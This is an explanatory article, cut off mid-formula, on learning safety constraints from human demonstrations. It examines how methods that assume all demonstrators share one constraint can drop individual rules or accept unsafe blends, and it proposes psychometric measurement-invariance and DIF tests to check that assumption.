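# Testing whether different human demonstrators share the same safety constraints

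## What demonstrators, constraints and measurement invariance are

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in which a machine learns a task from recordings of people doing it, called demonstrators, instead of from rules written by an engineer. The demonstrators' behaviour also carries information about safety limits, which some methods try to extract. For example, a household robot might learn kitchen work from recordings of four people cooking and washing up. None of them breaks a plate or walks away from a lit stove. But one keeps kosher and never lets the meat knife near the cheese, even when that would save time, while the other three use whichever knife is closest. Is there a rule about knives, and should the robot follow it?

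The learning methods mostly avoid this by assuming that everyone in the recordings obeys the same limits. Psychologists make a related assumption when they give one questionnaire to people in several countries, which is that the questions measure the same thing everywhere. They call this property measurement invariance and have statistical tests for it. In principle, similar tests could check whether demonstrators share the same limits.

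### The decision problem

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use a similar example, in which a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Researchers describe such a case mathematically as a chain of decisions. A state is the situation at one moment (where the plates are, whether the stove is on). An action is what the robot or person does next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the record of states and actions when someone follows a policy from start to finish. The reward is a number for how well an action serves the goal, such as one point for every plate that reaches the cupboard.

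If reward were all that mattered, the best policy would simply be the one with the highest expected total. A constraint is a limit that holds whatever the goal, and it enters through a second number, the cost, which might be one for every broken plate. Write J(π, f) for the total of some quantity f that the policy π collects in a session, on average:

J(π, f) = E[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. With r for reward and c for cost, the constrained decision problem is then

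maximise J(π, r) over all policies π, subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ

The number δ is the limit on expected cost. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the constraint hard when δ equals the lowest possible cost, which is usually zero, and soft when δ is higher. In the kitchen, δ = 0 means that no plate may ever break. With δ = 0.01, the policy may break one plate per hundred sessions on average. A single session with three broken plates is then no violation if enough other sessions have none, so a recording of one broken plate doesn't prove that the person had no limit.

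### Inferring a limit from what people leave undone

When an engineer can write down c and δ, standard algorithms solve this problem. Inverse constraint learning does the reverse and infers the constraint from the trajectories and the reward.

We can infer constraints from the reward that demonstrators could have gained but didn't. Suppose twelve plates are waiting on the table and the reward favours speed. Without any constraint, the best policy is to carry all twelve at once, but the person in the recording carries four at a time over three trips. She gave up reward, and a likely reason is that something forbids tall stacks. Kim and colleagues state the general principle that actions the reward-maximising policy takes and the expert's policy doesn't are probably forbidden.

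The program first finds the best policy with no constraints and compares it with the recordings. Where that policy gains reward by doing something the demonstrators avoid, the program adds a candidate prohibition, finds the best policy under it, and repeats the comparison. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent crossing a grid. The agent first goes straight to the goal, while the expert goes around one region. Over a few rounds, the program marks off that region until the two routes match.

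The method needs the reward in advance because many different pairings of reward and constraint can account for the same recordings, as Liu and colleagues explain. Even when the reward is known, the data can't distinguish between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never enters. In practice, programs tend to err towards prohibiting such states. If the recordings only show a person making toast and never opening the fridge, a program that learns from them alone may well infer that the fridge is off limits.

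Kim and colleagues address this problem by using recordings of several tasks in the same environment. Someone cooking dinner opens the fridge, so opening it must be allowed, whereas nobody breaks plates in any task. This method requires the constraints to stay the same when the task changes, and the paper explicitly assumes that the dynamics (how actions change the state) and the safety constraints "are consistent across tasks".

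The sentence is very plausible as a claim about tasks, since a plate is as breakable at breakfast as at dinner. But the formula that the program solves has one policy for each task and a single c for all of them, with no term for who produced which policy. If one person made the toast and another cooked the dinner, using this formula implicitly assumes that both people obey the same constraint. This is the shared-constraint assumption, that all demonstrators in a dataset obey the same constraint. It justifies pooling, which means fitting one model to everybody's data together.

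According to Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, existing approaches typically assume that the demonstrations come from a single expert or from several experts with identical objectives. Their own method allows the experts to pursue different objectives, but it still assumes that they share a set of constraints, which it infers along with their individual preferences.

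### When two groups answer differently

Psychological and educational testing has a case similar to that of the kosher cook. A latent trait, such as skill at arithmetic or general caution, is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, so researchers infer it from answers to items, the single questions of a test. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for biology teachers, notes that the simplest estimate of the trait is the total score.

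The tutorial uses an example from mathematics teaching. A question that asks pupils to work out a waiter's tip is meant to measure their grasp of percentages. A pupil who is still learning English may know "tip" only as the end of a pencil, and get the question wrong even though they can calculate 15% of a number. The invented figures below compare that question with a plain one ("What is 15% of 200?") for native speakers and language learners. In this example, 70% of the native speakers are strong at percentages, against 30% of the learners, perhaps because the learners' previous schools taught the topic later.

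| Question and group | Strong pupils correct | Weak pupils correct | Whole group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, native speakers | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| Plain question, language learners | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| Tip question, native speakers | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| Tip question, language learners | 60% | 20% | 32% |

On the plain question, the groups are 16 points apart, but pupils of the same ability do equally well in both groups. The whole gap arises because one group has more strong pupils. Psychometricians call this impact, a real group difference in the latent trait. On the tip question, the gap is 36 points, and 20 remain when you compare strong pupils with strong pupils and weak with weak. This remainder is differential item functioning (DIF), a group difference in responses to one item among people with the same level of the latent trait. Dorans and Holland drew this distinction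 in *DIF Detection and Description* (1992) for the Educational Testing Service, the American testing organisation. They based it on the principle that one should compare the comparable.

Measurement invariance is the absence of such leftovers. The psychologist William Meredith gave the usual formal definition in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate it in arguing that personality tests made for people may not measure the same traits in language models. With X for the responses, θ for the latent trait and g for the group, it requires that

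F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ) for every value of X, θ and g

where F is the probability distribution of the responses. Wu, Li and Zumbo put it into words: the probability of an observed score, given the person's true score and group, is the same as the probability given the true score alone. Once you know how good a pupil is at percentages, learning which group the pupil belongs to tells you nothing further about the answers. The definition permits any amount of impact. (In practice researchers usually test weaker versions, which come in levels.)

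Total scores can't show whether measurement invariance holds. *Checking Equity* includes a real biology test on which men and women had significantly different total scores although the items were not biased. It also includes a simulated test on which two groups had exactly the same distribution of total scores although some items were biased against one group. Checking for invariance requires comparing the groups' responses to each item among people matched on the trait.

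Matching on the trait is difficult because the only evidence about it is the answers. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that responses alone can't separate impact from DIF. Raising one group's average trait and lowering all of that group's item effects to compensate leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale, most often with an anchor, which is an item assumed to work the same way in all groups.

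DIF also doesn't prove that an item is unfair. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the example of a licensing test for nurses, in which women might find a question about breast cancer easier than equally knowledgeable men do. The question is fair and should stay because all nurses ought to know the answer, though it might have to be removed from a test of general knowledge.

### Demonstrators as test takers

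Demonstrators can take the place of the pupils. An item is then a kind of situation in which crossing a limit would benefit the person, such as a tall stack of plates, a pan that could simmer while the cook takes a phone call, or a meat knife lying next to the cheese. The response is whether the person crosses the limit. The latent trait is general caution, and the groups might be countries, professions or households. No published work appears to set out this correspondence, so it is a proposal.

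On this reading, impact means that one group is more careful overall, making smaller stacks and watching the stove more closely. The kosher cook is a case of DIF, because she is about as careful as the others with plates and pans but treats knives entirely differently. Counting violations would miss this difference for the same reason that total scores mislead, since two groups can cross the same number of limits but not the same ones. Zieky's warning also applies here. A test could establish that her limit differs from the others', but whether the robot should adopt it depends on whose kitchen it will work in.

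Demonstrators also differ in their goals and skill. Someone who carries four plates when twelve would fit may be obeying a limit, but she may also be in no hurry or have weak wrists. For differing goals, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews work going back to 2011 in which programs sort trajectories into clusters and fit a separate reward function to each cluster. For differing skill, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a way to learn from several demonstrators when none of them is optimal.

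Constraints that differ between demonstrators have received less attention. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method that learns a single soft constraint, and leaves demonstrations from multiple experts to future work. Liu and colleagues' survey tabulates 18 methods, 14 of which are for a single agent. One of the other four, by Qiao and colleagues (2023), drops the assumption of a common constraint. That is progress, but a program can fit separate constraints to different people without anyone having tested whether separate constraints were needed.

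No published study appears to have tested measurement invariance on constraints learned from demonstrations. Several of the methods needed for such a test do exist, mostly in educational testing, where computer-based tasks now record every click. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, estimate a latent trait from sequences of actions in the same kind of decision problem as the robot's. In their model, a person picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(β·A(s, a)), where A scores how good the action is and β is the person's ability. As β rises from near zero, the person goes from acting at random to nearly always choosing the best action. In logs from an educational science game, estimated ability correlated at 0.58 with players' rewards.

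However, the scores A are the same for everyone. Xu and Ji point out that an earlier model with a common reward may attribute differences in goals to differences in ability, and it would presumably do the same with differences in limits. For example, if the kosher cook walked across the kitchen for another knife, a model like this one would rate her as a slightly worse cook.

Actions in a recording also depend on one another, whereas test questions are supposed to be independent. According to *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Choice Measurement Model for Problem-Solving Process Data* (2019), each action resembles a test item, but the actions are not independent even among people with the same trait. For example, someone who has just put the meat knife in the sink won't face the same choice a minute later.

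The published method closest to the missing test deals with this by looking at steps from one state to the next. Han, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Group Differences and Measurement Fairness in Process Data*, define DIF as a group difference in the probability of such a step among people of equal ability. They applied their model to a task from PISA 2012, the international school assessment, in which students buy a train ticket from a virtual machine. Among the 1,672 Finnish students, 57.5% succeeded, compared with 70.3% of the 1,752 Australian students. Using the model, they estimated that the Australians' average ability was 0.29 Finnish standard deviations higher, and they found no clear country effect on any of the 27 possible steps. They therefore attribute the gap in success rates to ability, which makes it impact rather than DIF.

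Two features of that study would be hard to reproduce in a kitchen. The researchers knew beforehand which steps were correct, whereas inverse constraint learning has to find out which steps are forbidden. They also assumed that most steps work alike in both countries instead of using anchors. That assumption is reasonable for a carefully designed exam but much less certain for people's habits at home.

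The closest argument on the AI side is in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which discusses training language models on people's judgments of their answers. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement is then a failure of measurement invariance, since they are judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend DIF analysis for finding such cases. Their own experiments measure how consistent raters are, and they note that consistency checks can't detect this problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" in the same unusual way will look reliable, just as the kosher cook who always avoids the meat knife would.

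## How learning methods assume one constraint, and what pooling does when it is false

Much of the current work on learning constraints from demonstrations builds on three ideas published between 2019 and 2023. The first is to search for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. The second is to play a reward-seeking policy against a candidate constraint until the policy behaves as safely as the demonstrators. The third is to treat any blend of the demonstrators' behavior as safe. Each approach has a different step that works only if all the demonstrators share the same constraints, so the approaches go wrong in different ways when they don't.

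### Forbidding what nobody does

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a model of how people choose routes. Picture a floor made up of square cells, and let R(ξ) be the total reward of a trajectory ξ, which is higher for shorter walks. People mostly take good routes but not always the best one, so the model makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(R(ξ)). A route with one more point of reward is then about 2.7 times as likely. If C is a set of forbidden cells, the model becomes

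P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

where Z(C) adds up exp(R) over all trajectories that avoid C. A larger C leaves fewer trajectories, which makes Z smaller and each remaining trajectory more probable. The recordings as a whole are therefore most probable under the C that rules out as many tempting routes as possible without ruling out a single recorded one.

Scobee and Sastry point out that, taken literally, this would mean forbidding every cell that doesn't appear in the recordings. Their program avoids that by adding one prohibition at a time, each time picking the one that removes the most probable unrecorded routes. It stops when the next prohibition would barely improve the fit. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the program missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so that move would probably have been absent from the 100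 trajectories even without the ban. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor with one-foot cells. The program correctly placed an obstacle in the middle but also forbade three free cells.

The shared-constraint assumption enters when the program multiplies the probabilities of all the recordings together, because every factor contains the same C. Scobee and Sastry note that the program can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it perfectly, and that otherwise it may learn a less restrictive set. They were referring to failed attempts, such as a walker bumping into the obstacle, but a demonstrator with different rules affects the formula in the same way.

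*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) kept the same likelihood but replaced the list of cells with a neural network that rates each state-action pair between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). This extended the method to continuous movement, where nobody can list the cells. Here too, a single expert policy with a single set of constraints produces all the trajectories.

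Shah and colleagues relaxed part of this in May 2026 with Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), which allows for demonstrators who want different things. MOCI assumes that there are K types of demonstrator. Type k makes up a share pₖ of the data and has its own preference weights wₖ, which determine how much reward Rₖ(ξ) it gets from a trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is then

P(ξ) = Σₖ pₖ · exp(Rₖ(ξ)) / Z(C, wₖ) if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

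The shares and weights are indexed by k but C is not, so all types have the same forbidden cells. Shah and colleagues justify this assumption with the example of city traffic, where some drivers are aggressive and others cautious, but the same speed limits and lane boundaries apply to all of them.

The trajectories are not labelled by type, so the program alternates between sorting them and fitting the model. It first calculates the probability that each type produced each trajectory. If a route has probability 0.03 under one type's preferences and 0.01 under the other's, and the types are equally common, the route counts 75% towards the first. Next, the program updates each type's share and adjusts its weights until they reproduce the kind of ground its trajectories cover. It then searches for constraints among the cells that no demonstrator of any type visited. It tests each of these cells,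 forbids the one that most raises the likelihood of the whole dataset, and repeats this until the gain falls below a threshold. Then it sorts the trajectories again, using the longer list of forbidden cells.

Shah and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid with grass, rocks, plain tiles and water. One simulated walker preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. The program received ten trajectories from each, shuffled and without labels. It recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several dry tiles as forbidden because neither walker had ever gone there.

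They also tested fitting a single set of preferences to both walkers. Over 50 randomly generated datasets, the program found 93.5% of the forbidden cells when it assumed one set of preferences and 95.5% when it assumed two. It wrongly forbade 2.2% and 2.1% of the free cells, respectively. These differences are small compared with the variation between datasets, as the share of forbidden cells found had a standard deviation of more than ten percentage points. Pooling walkers with different goals therefore did little harm here, but both walkers faced the same water, so the experiment did not test pooling walkers with different limits.

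In one of the headline results, MOCI's error in recovering the constraints on a 5-by-5 grid was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Its error across the 50 datasets was also 0.027 with only one type of preference, so the separate preferences probably explain little of its advantage over the earlier methods.

No published paper appears to work out what happens when the demonstrators' limits differ, but this follows directly from the likelihood. Suppose four equally short routes cross a room, each through its own cell, numbered 1 to 4. Person A never enters cells 1 or 2, and person B never enters cells 2 or 3. Each makes ten trips, which A divides between cells 3 and 4 and B divides between cells 1 and 4.

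| Forbidden cells | Probability of each trip | Probability of all 20 trips, compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2, for both | 1/3 | about 315 times as high |
| 1 and 2, for both | 1/2, but 0 for B's trips through cell 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 for A, 2 and 3 for B | 1/2 | about 1,050,000 times as high |

The last row describes what happened and fits the recordings by far the best, but a program with a single C can't represent it. Cell 2 is the only one of these cells that no demonstrator visited, so it is the only one the program can put on the list. The program therefore misses A's ban on cell 1 and B's ban on cell 3.

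The output would not alert the engineer. Forbidding cell 2 makes the recordings 315 times as probable, a gain of 0.29 per trip on the logarithmic scale. This exceeds the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in the 50-dataset comparison, so the program would add the cell and report a clear improvement.

The number of demonstrators on each side doesn't matter either. If 99 demonstrators never entered cell 1 and the hundredth went through it once, that one trip would have zero probability under a ban, and so the product over all demonstrators would also be zero. The result for each cell therefore depends on its most permissive demonstrator, who can be a different person each time. In a kitchen, cell 1 might be cutting cheese with the meat knife, cell 2 carrying twelve plates at once, and cell 3 leaving a pan on the stove to answer the phone. A kosher cook never does the first two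 but will leave a pan to simmer. Her neighbour uses any knife but never carries twelve plates or leaves the stove. A robot that learned from both would keep its stacks small, but it would cut cheese with the meat knife, which breaks the kosher cook's rule, and leave pans unattended, which breaks the neighbour's.

MOCI could recover some of the lost information, but as preferences rather than constraints. With two types and features that distinguish the cells, it could model A as disliking cell 1 and B as disliking cell 3. The robot would then break A's rule for a large enough reward.

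### A game with one constraint and many policies

Kim and colleagues set up the inference as a game between two players, both of them parts of the program. One player picks a constraint c from a class of candidates. The other trains a policy π to collect as much reward as it can under that constraint. The constraint player's aim is to find costs that the learned policy runs up and the expert's policy π_E doesn't, which means making

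J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

as large as possible, where J is the average total per session as before. The two players take turns, which produces the rounds of prohibiting and retraining described earlier. Kim and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns at least the expert's reward and violates the true constraint hardly any more than the expert does.

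The policy player needs to know how much cost is allowed. With a single task, the program takes this from the recordings and sets the limit δ to J(π_E, c), the average cost of the expert's own behaviour. With several tasks that no longer works, since a new task comes without an expert whose cost could serve as the limit. Kim and colleagues therefore set the limit to zero and screen the candidates before the game starts. A constraint stays in only if

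J(π_Eᵏ, c) ≤ 0 for every task k

where π_Eᵏ is the expert policy for task k. In other words, every demonstrator in the dataset has to satisfy it.

Liu and colleagues' survey classifies this method as one for experts who share a constraint but have different rewards, and later work has kept that assumption. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task game to train functions that keep a controller out of unsafe states. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) also assumes that safe demonstrations from several tasks all satisfy a shared constraint, but it describes a single expert demonstrating every task, which makes the assumption much easier to believe.

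Applying the screening to A and B gives the same result as the likelihood did. If costs can't be negative, any candidate that puts a cost on cell 1 fails because of B, and any that puts one on cell 3 fails because of A. A candidate that puts a cost only on cell 2 passes.

Whether the engineer discovers the disagreement depends on the class of candidate constraints. Suppose the engineer gives the program only two house rulebooks to choose from, one that forbids cells 1 and 2 and another that forbids cells 2 and 3. The demonstrations violate both, so no candidate remains and the engineer finds out that something is wrong. A neural network can represent almost any constraint, including very weak ones that every demonstrator satisfies, so the program always finds one that fits and the disagreement stays hidden. A flexible class is usually an advantage in machine learning, but here it removes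 the engineer's only warning.

Soft limits go wrong in another way. Say the cost is the number of plates that a household chips in a year. Half the recordings come from households that accept two a year and half from households that accept six, and all of them work as fast as their limit permits. If the program pools everyone as a single expert and sets the limit to the average cost, as in the single-task game, it gets

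δ = ½ · 2 + ½ · 6 = 4

No household has this limit. A robot that uses it chips twice as many plates as the careful households accept, and works more slowly than the others would like. The limit also depends on who agreed to take part. If three quarters of the recordings came from careful households, it would be 3, and if a quarter did, it would be 5. Each demonstrator shifts an average a little, but with hard prohibitions, one lenient demonstrator is enough to remove a rule for everybody.

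A good fit does not show that the demonstrators share one limit, because a limit of 4 reproduces the pooled average perfectly. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* raises a similar concern about experts who perform imperfectly. It hypothesizes that its method would learn alternative constraints under which their behaviour is optimal. The method would presumably do something similar with two groups of competent people who have different limits.

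### Treating blends of safe behaviour as safe

Both approaches so far require the reward, or at least the features it depends on, to be known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works when the reward is unknown. It represents each demonstrator as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, such as speed or distance to other cars. The point's coordinates are the demonstrator's average totals for those features, with later moments counting slightly less. The method then builds the convex hull of these points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, and accepts any policy whose point falls inside.

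The guarantee that everything in the hull is safe rests on a short proof. Take two demonstrators with policies π₁ and π₂, and a blend that follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ the rest of the time. If costs are weighted sums of the features, then

J(blend, c) = λ · J(π₁, c) + (1 − λ) · J(π₂, c) ≤ ξ

where ξ is the limit on the cost. The inequality holds because J(π₁, c) and J(π₂, c) are each at most ξ. With one limit for the first person and another for the second, the proof stops there.

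Lindner and colleagues also show that the hull is the largest set one can safely accept, because for any policy outside it, some constraint fits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. Kim and colleagues object that a program that accepts only policies in the hull can only replay earlier behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. Both are right, since accepting anything beyond the hull safely requires a further assumption, and Kim and colleagues make one by supplying a class of plausible constraints.

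In simulations on 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain cells, the method consistently produced safe policies, while three alternatives that learned rewards instead of constraints did not. In a driving simulator, the program learned from cars that turned left or right at a crossing, then had to drive straight on itself. It remained safe but needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. The researchers generated all of these demonstrations under the same constraints, as the guarantee's proof requires.

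Now suppose the limits differ. Let cost 1 be the number of minutes a week that a lit stove is left unattended, and cost 2 the number of plates chipped in a month. A's only limit is one unattended minute, and B's only limit is one chipped plate. A's recordings have costs of (1, 5) and B's have costs of (5, 1), so their hull is the straight line between those two points.

| Policy (cost 1, cost 2) | Within A's cap? | Within B's cap? | In the convex set? |
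|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | Yes | No | Yes |
| (5, 1) | No | Yes | Yes |
| (3, 3) | No | No | Yes |
| (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | No |

The program accepts the midpoint (3, 3), which breaks both caps with three minutes of unattended stove and three chipped plates. Every point on the line except its two ends has more than 1 of each cost, so almost everything the program accepts is unacceptable to both demonstrators. The point (1, 1) would satisfy them both, but the program excludes it because nobody demonstrated it.

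The method can also be too strict. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues describe a further set of policies that must be unsafe if every demonstrator gets the most reward that the shared limits allow. Roughly, they argue that someone who chose (1, 5) when (5, 1) was also available must like going in that direction, so she would have gone further if it had been safe. By this reasoning, (0.5, 5.5) is unsafe. But A would not object to it, since it leaves the stove unattended for only half a minute. She stopped at (1, 5) because her own cap ruled out (5, 1), which she might well have preferred.

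*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a version of the idea to language models. It describes safe text as a region with flat sides in the space of a model's internal features. Finding a hull in so many dimensions would take too much computation, so the method trains a classifier to find the sides. This removes the strict rule that every blend of two demonstrations is safe, but the method still fits one region to all the data.

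### Why researchers pool anyway

Learning a separate constraint for each demonstrator means learning each one from a single person's behavior. This leads to the problem of the toast recordings, from which a program may conclude that the fridge is off limits. Kim and colleagues describe the extreme case. If the learned policy has some chance of entering every cell, the constraint player does best by forbidding every cell that the expert never visited.

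Their maze experiment shows how much more varied data can help. A simulated four-legged robot had to reach one of ten goals in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty, and the program had to work out where the walls were. From a single task, the program learned so many false walls that more than half of the ten tasks would have become impossible. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them or taking their maximum didn't help. The program recovered most of the maze only when it used the data from all ten tasks together.

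Scobee and Sastry's program also inferred fewer false prohibitions as the number of demonstrations rose, and so did MOCI. When Shah and colleagues kept the number of trajectories at 20 but enlarged the grid from 25 to 100 cells, false prohibitions became slightly more common because the trajectories covered a smaller share of the grid. Lindner and colleagues can prove that their safe set grows to include the best safe policy only if the demonstrations are diverse enough.

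Coverage remains a problem in newer methods that don't infer an explicit constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents a method that lowers the estimated value of any state unlike those in the demonstrations, so the learner tends to stay near demonstrated states. In four simulated tasks, the method had lower violation costs than methods that infer constraints explicitly. The paper still lists coverage as a limitation, and warns that the learner can be too cautious or not cautious enough where demonstrations are sparse.

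The arithmetic of coverage favours pooling strongly. Suppose four people share a kitchen and a permitted action, such as opening the fridge, comes up in one session out of ten. With ten sessions from one person, the chance that she never opens the fridge is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With all forty sessions together it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. For a kitchen with fifty such actions, a program that learns from one person would find about 17 of them missing from its recordings, and a program that learns from all four would find less than one missing. (This assumes that everyone has the same habits. If one of them never cooks and so never needs the fridge, then no number of recordings of that person will help, and the other three are worth even more.)

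Identifying a constraint exactly takes far more data still. Kim and colleagues show that it can require as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, or 400 for a 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves. They consider this unrealistic and aim instead for good average results on new tasks. The number of tasks needed for that grows only slowly with the number of candidate constraints. Even so, few engineers with a small dataset will want to split it into four parts.

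The maze result is weaker evidence for pooling data from different people than it looks, because Kim and colleagues generated all their experts with the same algorithm and the same walls. They pooled ten tasks under one set of limits. This suggests getting coverage by recording each person doing many different things, which has fewer drawbacks than pooling people. If the kosher cook makes breakfast, bakes, washes up and puts away the shopping, her recordings will soon show that the fridge is allowed, without mixing in anyone else's knife habits. Where that isn't possible, some pooling across people is probably unavoidable.

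The same recordings can fit either shared or different constraints. Suppose A never enters cell 1 and B often does. A may have a rule against it, or her errands may never have led there. A pooled program treats the cell as allowed for both, which is wrong if A has a rule. A program that fits A separately will probably forbid the cell, even if she just had no reason to go there. A false prohibition makes the robot slower or less useful, while a missing one can lead to what the rule was meant to prevent.

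It would help to know how often A passed up a good opportunity to go through cell 1. If cell 1 was on one of two equally short routes and she has no rule against it, she should take that route about half the time. She would then avoid cell 1 by chance on two out of two trips one time in four, and on ten out of ten less than one time in a thousand. Trips on which cell 1 was never on a sensible route are not evidence of a rule, however many of them there are.

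## Levels of invariance and what each means for a constraint

To separate impact from DIF among demonstrators, an analyst needs a model of how a trait such as caution produces responses. Psychologists have such a model for questionnaires, and they test in a fixed order which parts of it are the same across groups.

### The factor model

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, explain the model with three survey statements about immigrants: that the country should welcome them, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. Respondents rate each statement on a seven-point scale. For a person in group g, the model of one answer is

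X = ν_g + λ_g · θ + ε

where θ is the latent trait, here a favourable attitude to immigration. The intercept ν_g is the average answer of people whose trait is zero, and the loading λ_g is how much the average answer rises when the trait rises by one. The error ε covers everything else that moves an answer, such as a misread word. Each statement has its own intercept and loading.

Researchers estimate the loadings from the covariances between answers. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance between two answers is the product of their loadings and the variance of the trait. Suppose the trait's variance in Germany is 1 and the three loadings are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The three covariances are then 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80. If all three are twice as large in the United States, the loadings may be the same and opinions may vary more there. But if the American covariances are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.40, a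 difference in variance alone cannot explain them. The simplest explanation is that the third loading is only 0.5 there.

The intercepts come from the averages. If the average American attitude is one unit more favourable and nothing else differs, the American averages should be higher by the loadings, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. A gap of 0.5 on the first statement and none on the other two would instead suggest a different intercept for the first statement, perhaps because the word for "welcome" is weaker in one of the languages.

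Configural invariance means that the same statements reflect the same trait in both groups, even if their loadings and intercepts differ. Leitgöb and colleagues write that this level alone doesn't permit any comparison between the groups.

Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so one unit of the trait means the same in both groups. Researchers can then compare how the trait relates to other things, such as how much attitudes change with each year of age, but they still can't compare averages. Similarly, a rise of five degrees is the same in Celsius and kelvin, but a reading of 20 is a different temperature on each scale.

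Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, so both groups have the same zero point and their average trait levels can be compared. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) report in *Measurement Invariance* that studies comparing many countries rarely reach this level, partly because it requires exact equality.

Strict invariance also requires the errors to have the same variance. Most applied studies don't test for it, because researchers using rating scales can compare average traits without it.

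### How researchers decide whether a level holds

Each level adds an equality to the one before. Researchers therefore fit the model twice, once without the new equality and once with it. The second version is a special case of the first (statisticians call such models nested), so it can't fit better, and researchers look at how much worse it fits.

The usual measure of misfit is chi-square, which grows with the distance between the averages and covariances that the model predicts and those in the data. D’Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2021), in *Scale length does matter*, write the test as

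T = χ²(equal) − χ²(free)

with degrees of freedom equal to the number of parameters that the equality saves. If the equality is true, T is on average about as large as that number. With four degrees of freedom, chance alone pushes T above 9.5 only one time in twenty.

*Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) includes a test of invariance between 4,649 boys and 4,842 girls on six questions about two traits, identity and self-efficacy. Requiring equal loadings raised chi-square by 13.5, and also requiring equal intercepts raised it by another 146.0, each with four degrees of freedom. Both equalities fail the test, the second by a much wider margin.

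But chi-square grows with sample size, and this sample had 9,491 people. The same differences among 200 people would have produced a T of about 7 for the intercepts, which is not significant. D'Urso and colleagues write that the test rejects invariance over trivial differences in large samples and misses real differences in small ones.

The comparative fit index (CFI) reduces this problem by dividing the model's misfit by that of a very poor model:

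CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here df is the degrees of freedom, and χ²₀ and df₀ belong to a baseline model in which the answers to different questions are unrelated. Subtracting the degrees of freedom removes the misfit expected by chance. A CFI of 1 means that no misfit remains beyond chance, and a CFI of 0 means that the model fits no better than the baseline. The top and bottom of the fraction both grow with sample size, so the effect of sample size mostly cancels out.

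For the boys and girls, the published figures imply a denominator of about 33,800. The model with equal loadings had a chi-square of 275.9 with 20 degrees of freedom, and the model with equal intercepts as well had 422.0 with 24. This gives

equal loadings: CFI = 1 − 255.9 / 33,800 = 0.992

equal loadings and intercepts: CFI = 1 − 398.0 / 33,800 = 0.988

By convention, researchers accept an equality if the CFI drops by no more than 0.01. Here it drops by about 0.004, so the questions meet this criterion. The use of changes in the CFI goes back to Cheung and Rensvold (2002), who simulated 20 fit indices for two groups. They recommended the CFI and two others because changes in these three didn't depend on sample size or model complexity. Liu, Liu and Okech (2026), in *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA*, are more sceptical of fixed cutoffs in general, which can be lenient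 in one study and strict in another.

The two criteria give different results for the boys and girls. Chi-square tests whether the intercepts are exactly equal, and with this many people it's fairly clear that they aren't. The CFI shows that treating them as equal barely worsens the fit.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of criterion. *Problematic smartphone use is more strongly associated with academic procrastination* compares students at two educational stages. At the scalar level, the CFI dropped by only 0.007, while chi-square rose by 107.54 with 22 degrees of freedom, so the equality again passed on one criterion (CFI) and failed on the other (chi-square). That analysis treated the answers as continuous numbers. When the researchers treated them as ordered categories, which suits a rating scale better, even the equality of the loadings failed, and they decided not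 to compare the groups' average traits.

### Yes-or-no responses

Taking a shortcut or refraining is a response with only two categories. The straight line of the factor model suits it badly, because a line eventually predicts probabilities above 100%. Educational testers use a curve instead, and the standard one is the two-parameter logistic model. In the form that Wallin and Huang give, it is

logit P(Y = 1) = aθ + d

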